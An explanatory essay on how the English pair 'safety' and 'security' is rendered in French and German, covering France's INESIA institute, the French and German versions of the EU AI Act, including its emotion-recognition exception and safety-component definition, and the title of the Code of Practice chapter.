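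*Sécurité* could include safety even if the name divides the work between its two nouns. On that reading, *évaluation* corresponds to LNE's first mission, testing reliability and performance, and *sécurité* to the second, "securing advanced models". In English, that phrase sounds like protecting a model from thieves. But ANSSI's general description of INESIA mentions studying how advanced AI behaves and limiting large-scale risks, which is close to what the British government meant by "safety" in 2023.

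ANSSI, Inria and LNE do not explain in their accounts of the institute why its name uses *sécurité*. The idea that the founders meant both safety and security is therefore an inference from how officials used the word and the work they gave the institute. It is also possible that nobody thought about the question, since *sécurité* was the obvious word for a French official to use.

### The English names

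INESIA does not seem to have one fixed English name. All of the following appeared within two months of its launch. The last row comes from a law firm's commentary, De Giovanni (2025), in *The AI Race*.

| Source | English wording |
|---|---|
| LNE | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security |
| Inria | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI |
| Campus France | institute for "the evaluation and safety of AI"; also for "assessing and securing artificial intelligence" |
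| De Giovanni | "AI safety institute"; also "national institute for AI security" |

LNE and Inria, both members of INESIA, use "Security" in its English name, though they order the words differently. InDiplomacy's report, based on Foreign Ministry material, gives the same name as LNE. "Evaluation and Security" is therefore the closest thing to an official English name, and it is the best linguistic argument for reading "sécurité" as security.

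But it is not a very strong one, because *sécurité* looks like "security" and a translator in a hurry will often pick the English word that resembles the French one. LNE's translator wrote "Security" in the name and, a few paragraphs later, "safety" for what was probably the same noun. The verb in the title of SGDSN's web page on the institute, *Évaluer et sécuriser l'IA*, does not help much either. *Sécuriser* usually means "to secure", but it can also mean making something less prone to accidents, as when a French mayor wants to *sécuriser* a road junction.

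De Giovanni's alternation is easier to defend than it looks, because both terms are accurate. "AI safety institute" describes the type of body INESIA was, and "national institute for AI security" is a translation of its French name. But an English reader who sees both within a few lines might well wonder whether France had opened two institutes.

### Why not "sûreté"?

French already had another word, "sûreté", for what these institutes do. In January 2024, a year before INESIA, the think tank Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* called the foreign institutes "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA". If the government had also used "sûreté", readers who knew the convention could have distinguished the French name from one about national security.

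Most others wrote *sécurité*. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used "instituts de sécurité de l'IA" in its French recommendations for the Seoul summit. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) wrote "instituts pour la sécurité de l'IA" in the same month. Canada later put *sécurité* in the French name of its own safety institute. The *Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA*, a French non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, is called the French Center for AI Safety in English. People who work on AI safety in French usually translate "safety" as *sécurité*, and INESIA's name follows that usage.

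The French summary of the International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, uses both nouns for the same idea. Its title has "sûreté de l'IA", while its page header has "sécurité de l'IA avancée". The header resembles the title of the May 2024 interim report, which in English included the phrase "the Safety of Advanced AI". Perhaps the translators switched to *sûreté* for the final report and overlooked the header. The English original does not make the distinction that the two French words might suggest.

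METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has published a sample safety policy in French whose title contains "Sécurité et de Sûreté". The English term is "Safety and Security Framework", so if the translation keeps the English order, *sécurité* means safety and *sûreté* means security, the reverse of Institut Montaigne's choice. Elsewhere in the document, the phrase is just "cadre de sécurité". METR states that a large language model translated the document and may have made mistakes, so this is poor evidence of how French people write. But it does show what can happen when a translator needs two French nouns for the English pair. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. INESIA's list includes most of these under *sécurité* alone.

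France's Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française publishes French equivalents for foreign technical terms, which civil servants are supposed to use. A ruling on "AI safety" could settle the question, but if one exists, it has not made usage uniform.

*Sûreté* would have been an awkward choice for SGDSN in particular, because its aviation and nuclear staff might have understood the word differently in the institute's name. SGDSN's activity report for 2024 lists a meeting of the interministerial commission on *sûreté aérienne*, where the word means protecting aircraft from attack. That year SGDSN also took over the secretariat of the council that sets France's nuclear policy, and in nuclear law *sûreté* means preventing accidents. Even in aviation the usage varies, since the report also counts government exercises on *sécurité aérienne*, apparently including one about a terrorist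 crisis in the air.

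## What happens to the two words in the German and French AI Act?

The EU's AI Act exists in 24 languages, and its German version uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security. The French version mostly uses *sécurité* for both, but it also uses *sûreté* to mean safety in one definition and security in an annex. The context nearly always shows which meaning the lawmakers intended. The ambiguity matters most in the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has an exception for "safety reasons". An employer who wanted to use it to watch staff for signs of theft could try to rely on the German or French wording, but would very probably lose.

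The European Union's AI Act regulates AI largely as a product. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not "safety" or "security". The table compares the English text with the German version, *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), and the French version, *Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles.

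| Provision | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1(1), aims | health, safety | Gesundheit, Sicherheit | santé, sécurité |
| Recital 4, useful fields | security, justice | Sicherheit, Justiz | la sécurité, la justice |
| Recital 8, EU ambitions | secure | sicher | sûre |
| Article 2(3), exemption | national security | nationale Sicherheit | sécurité nationale |
| Article 5(1)(h), police use | physical safety | körperliche Unversehrtheit | sécurité physique |
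| Article 3(65), systemic risk | safety, public security | die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit | la sûreté, la sécurité publique |
| Annex I, title of Regulation 300/2008 | civil aviation security | Sicherheit in der Zivilluftfahrt | sûreté de l'aviation civile |
| Article 3(14) | safety component | Sicherheitsbauteil | composant de sécurité |
| Recital 55 | cybersecurity | Cybersicherheit | cybersécurité |
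| Article 5(1)(f), emotion recognition | safety reasons | Sicherheitsgründe | raisons de sécurité |

### What the neighbouring words show

The Act's aims in Article 1 include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Product law often pairs *Gesundheit* (health) with *Sicherheit*, so a German lawyer will read *Sicherheit* here as safety. In Recital 4, which lists fields where AI can be useful, *Sicherheit* appears next to *Justiz* (justice) and means security, roughly in the sense of policing. The same sentence also mentions *Lebensmittelsicherheit* (food safety). The French version uses *sécurité* in all three places. Both versions also use these nouns in a third sense, for legal certainty (*Rechtssicherheit*, *sécurité juridique*).

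The English text is not consistent either. Recital 3 uses "trustworthy and safe", while recital 8 uses "secure, trustworthy and ethical". German uses *sicher* in both recitals, and French uses *sûre*. The phrase in recital 8 comes from a statement by EU leaders in October 2020, and nothing in the recital suggests that they were thinking of hackers. Using one word in German and French loses no meaning here, and it avoids a distinction that English readers may see but nobody intended.

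In Article 2(3) the adjective "national" makes the meaning clear in all three languages. The article leaves national security to the member states and exempts AI systems whose only purposes are military, defence or national security. The adjective is easy to lose in a summary, though. Suppose a German journalist wrote that the Act does not apply to "Sicherheit". Readers might conclude that the police are exempt, when in fact the Act restricts their use of live facial recognition in public places and classes many of their other AI systems as high-risk. The sentence would also seem to contradict Article 1, where *Sicherheit* is one of the things the Act protects. (This is a constructed example, not a quotation from a newspaper.)

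Sometimes a translator can avoid the noun. Article 5(1)(h) allows the police to use live facial recognition for a few purposes, including preventing an imminent threat to people's lives or "physical safety". The German version uses *körperliche Unversehrtheit* (bodily integrity), a phrase from the German constitution that does not also mean security.

### Two French words for "safety"

The Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3(65) lists what such a risk may harm, including public health, "safety, public security" and fundamental rights. The German version translates both "safety" and "security" as "Sicherheit", giving "die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit", so a reader may at first take the repetition for a mistake, or the second item for an example of the first.

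Lawyers normally assume that each item in a list adds something, so the first *Sicherheit* must mean something other than public security, most likely safety. But in German police law, *öffentliche Sicherheit* already includes the protection of people's lives and health, so a German lawyer may find it hard to explain what the first word adds. This probably makes no difference in practice, because a serious effect on any one of the listed items can be enough.

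In point 65 of Article 3, the French translators wrote "la sûreté, la sécurité publique", presumably to avoid repeating *sécurité*. The list reads better than the German one, but the article now has two French words for "safety", because point 14 translates "safety component" as *composant de sécurité*. A reader who expects a law to use different words for different things might look for a difference in meaning between the two. The English text has "safety" in both places and the German has *Sicherheit*, so there is no good reason to think the lawmakers intended one.

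Annex I, a list of EU product laws, uses the two French words the other way round, because it includes the titles of two aviation laws, and in aviation *sûreté* means security and *sécurité* means safety. The translators had little choice but to keep the titles of existing laws. But a reader who learned from Article 3(65) that *sûreté* means safety would misread the title of Regulation 300/2008.

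*Sûreté* has a third meaning in the Act. Article 5(1)(h) mentions a *mesure de sûreté*, which in criminal law is a court order to confine a dangerous offender, for example in a psychiatric hospital. The German equivalent is *Maßregel der Sicherung*.

### Safety components and cybersecurity

The rules for a part of a product can depend on whether it is a "safety component". An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by Annex I and that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale. AI safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, are also high-risk.

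The EU's 2024 text of Article 3(14) defined a safety component as one that fulfils a "safety function", or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. In everyday German, a *Sicherheitsbauteil* could also be a lock or a burglar alarm, and the French *composant de sécurité* is just as broad.

Recital 55 explicitly separates safety from cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Its examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The German sentence is clear even though *Sicherheit* appears in both *Cybersicherheit* and *Sicherheitsbauteil*.

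The clarification is useful in English too. Suppose a waterworks uses AI to detect hackers. If the AI fails, a hacker might raise the pressure until a pipe bursts and injures someone. Without recital 55, one could argue that the AI is a safety component because its failure endangers people. The lawmakers therefore probably added the sentence to settle what counts as a safety component, not to help translators.

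Recital 55 still leaves room for some security. It excludes only components meant "solely" for cybersecurity, so a component that also serves another protective purpose can still qualify. The recital also describes safety components as systems that protect the "physical integrity" of infrastructure. An AI camera that spots saboteurs at the fence of a power station may well fit that description, although an engineer who classifies by cause would call it security. The legal term "safety component" is therefore somewhat broader than what that engineer means by safety, in English as well as in German and French.

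In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Of the provisions in the table, it changed the definition of a safety component and left Articles 2(3), 3(65) and 5(1)(f) unchanged. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The lawmakers said the old definition was unclear and might classify too many systems as high-risk.

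They were mainly worried about convenience features. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task, without any bearing on safety, is not a safety component. Under Article 6(1b), AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. Under Article 6(1c), an outside assessment no longer makes the AI in a product high-risk if the product needs that assessment only for other reasons, such as radio interference.

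The new definition helps German and French readers a little, because it puts "health" next to the ambiguous noun. But it still uses the word "safety" to define a safety function, and it does not state whether a thief counts as a risk to property.

The amendment also shows how broadly EU lawmakers use "safety" in English. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images needs "technical safety measures" to prevent this, even when users try to misuse the system. These measures target people with bad intentions, so they count as security if the two words are distinguished by cause. Elsewhere the amendment requires "security" measures for sensitive personal data that companies use to correct bias. The natural German translation for both kinds of measures is *Sicherheitsmaßnahmen*.

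### When language versions disagree

The Act's original language was English, and the German and French texts that the European Union circulated in May 2024 carry the note "OR. en" on their first page. The English text has no legal priority, because all the language versions are equally authentic. A German company may rely on the German version, but not on that version alone, because the law has to mean the same thing everywhere in the EU.

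The leading case on how courts reconcile the language versions is *Bouchereau*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1977. A London court was considering whether to recommend deporting a French worker after a drug conviction. It asked whether such a recommendation was a "measure" under a European directive. The British government pointed out that the English text used "measures" in two neighbouring articles, and argued that the word had to have the same, narrower meaning in both.

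The Court compared the other versions and found that all but the Italian used different words in the two articles. It concluded that it could not infer anything from the terminology. It held that when versions diverge, judges must interpret a provision by the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to. The same reasoning applies to the French AI Act, so a lawyer should not conclude much from the change from *sécurité* to *sûreté* within Article 3.

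An error in the German AI Act shows why such a rule is necessary. Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements. In the version published in July 2024, the German text places these requirements in "Titel III", but the Act has chapters, not titles. The text of May 2024 had "Titel II", so someone evidently corrected the number and overlooked the noun. German companies must still meet the requirements, since the French version correctly has "chapitre III" and the purpose of the definition is obvious.

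### Can an employer use emotion recognition against theft?

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. Suppose a warehouse owner in Hamburg installs cameras with software that flags nervous workers, on the theory that they may be stealing.

In English, the owner would have to argue that theft is a matter of safety, which sounds odd. The argument is much more natural in German. A shop might put up a sign saying that it films customers "aus Sicherheitsgründen", and most people would take this to include shoplifting. A French shop could write "pour des raisons de sécurité" with the same effect. On the wording alone, the German and French exceptions can therefore cover theft.

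The owner could also argue, even from the English text, that safety applies to property, because Article 3(14) refers to the "health and safety of persons or property". But that definition is about parts of products, where the mention of property makes sense because a faulty component can start a fire. It does not follow that "safety reasons" in a different article include catching thieves.

The purpose of the ban is a stronger argument against the owner. In recital 44, the lawmakers doubted that AI can reliably recognise emotions and worried about the imbalance of power between employers and workers. They described the exception as covering systems used "strictly" for medical or safety reasons, and gave therapeutic use as an example. Almost every employer has something that staff could steal, so the exception would leave little of the ban if preventing theft counted as a safety reason.

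The European Commission reached the same conclusion in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. They say that "safety reasons" cover only the protection of life and health, not the protection of property against theft or fraud, for example. The Commission also rejected general monitoring of stress at work and systems for detecting burnout or depression among staff. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the English wording and the purpose of the ban support the Commission's reading on theft, so a German or French court would very probably decide against the owner.

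The ban does not cover customers, because it protects people as workers, pupils and students. In the Commission's example, a supermarket or bank may use cameras to detect customers who seem about to commit a robbery, if it does not track its employees and has sufficient safeguards. The system would still be high-risk if it recognises emotions.

The scope of the safety exception is not obvious. The most familiar example, a system that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep, does not need the exception, because recital 18 classifies fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

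The ambiguity could still be expensive for an employer who read only the German or French article and not the guidelines. Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. An employer could misread the article this way, but the wording is not evidence that any employer has. Lawmakers could have removed the doubt in 2026, when they were adding new bans to Article 5, by changing "safety reasons" to "reasons of health and safety".

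### The title of the Code of Practice chapter

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. One of its three chapters, for models with systemic risk, is called "Safety and Security". The Code is official only in English, so a German or French translation of the chapter's title has no legal force of its own.

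The title is hard to translate because the chapter uses the two words for different duties. Its safety measures are meant to keep a model from doing harm, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, while its security measures are meant to keep outsiders from stealing the model. The chapter distinguishes the two mainly by whether the harm comes from the model or is done to it, so preventing a model from helping a terrorist make a biological weapon counts as safety.

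A German title cannot be "Sicherheit und Sicherheit". "Sicherheit und Schutz" (safety and protection) would work, but readers could not tell which word covers theft of the model. *Betriebssicherheit* and *Angriffssicherheit*, the pair behind DLR's "operational safety and attack security", would distinguish the two more clearly. But *Betriebssicherheit* suggests a machine that runs without accidents, which is too narrow for a chapter that also covers terrorism.

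French has two nouns for the title, but the Act doesn't make clear which should come first. A translator who followed Article 3(65) would use *sûreté* for safety and write "Sûreté et sécurité". One who started from *composant de sécurité* in Article 3(14) would write "Sécurité et sûreté", the order in METR's French framework. French readers could see from either title that the chapter covers two subjects, but they would have to read the chapter to learn which noun means safety and which means security.
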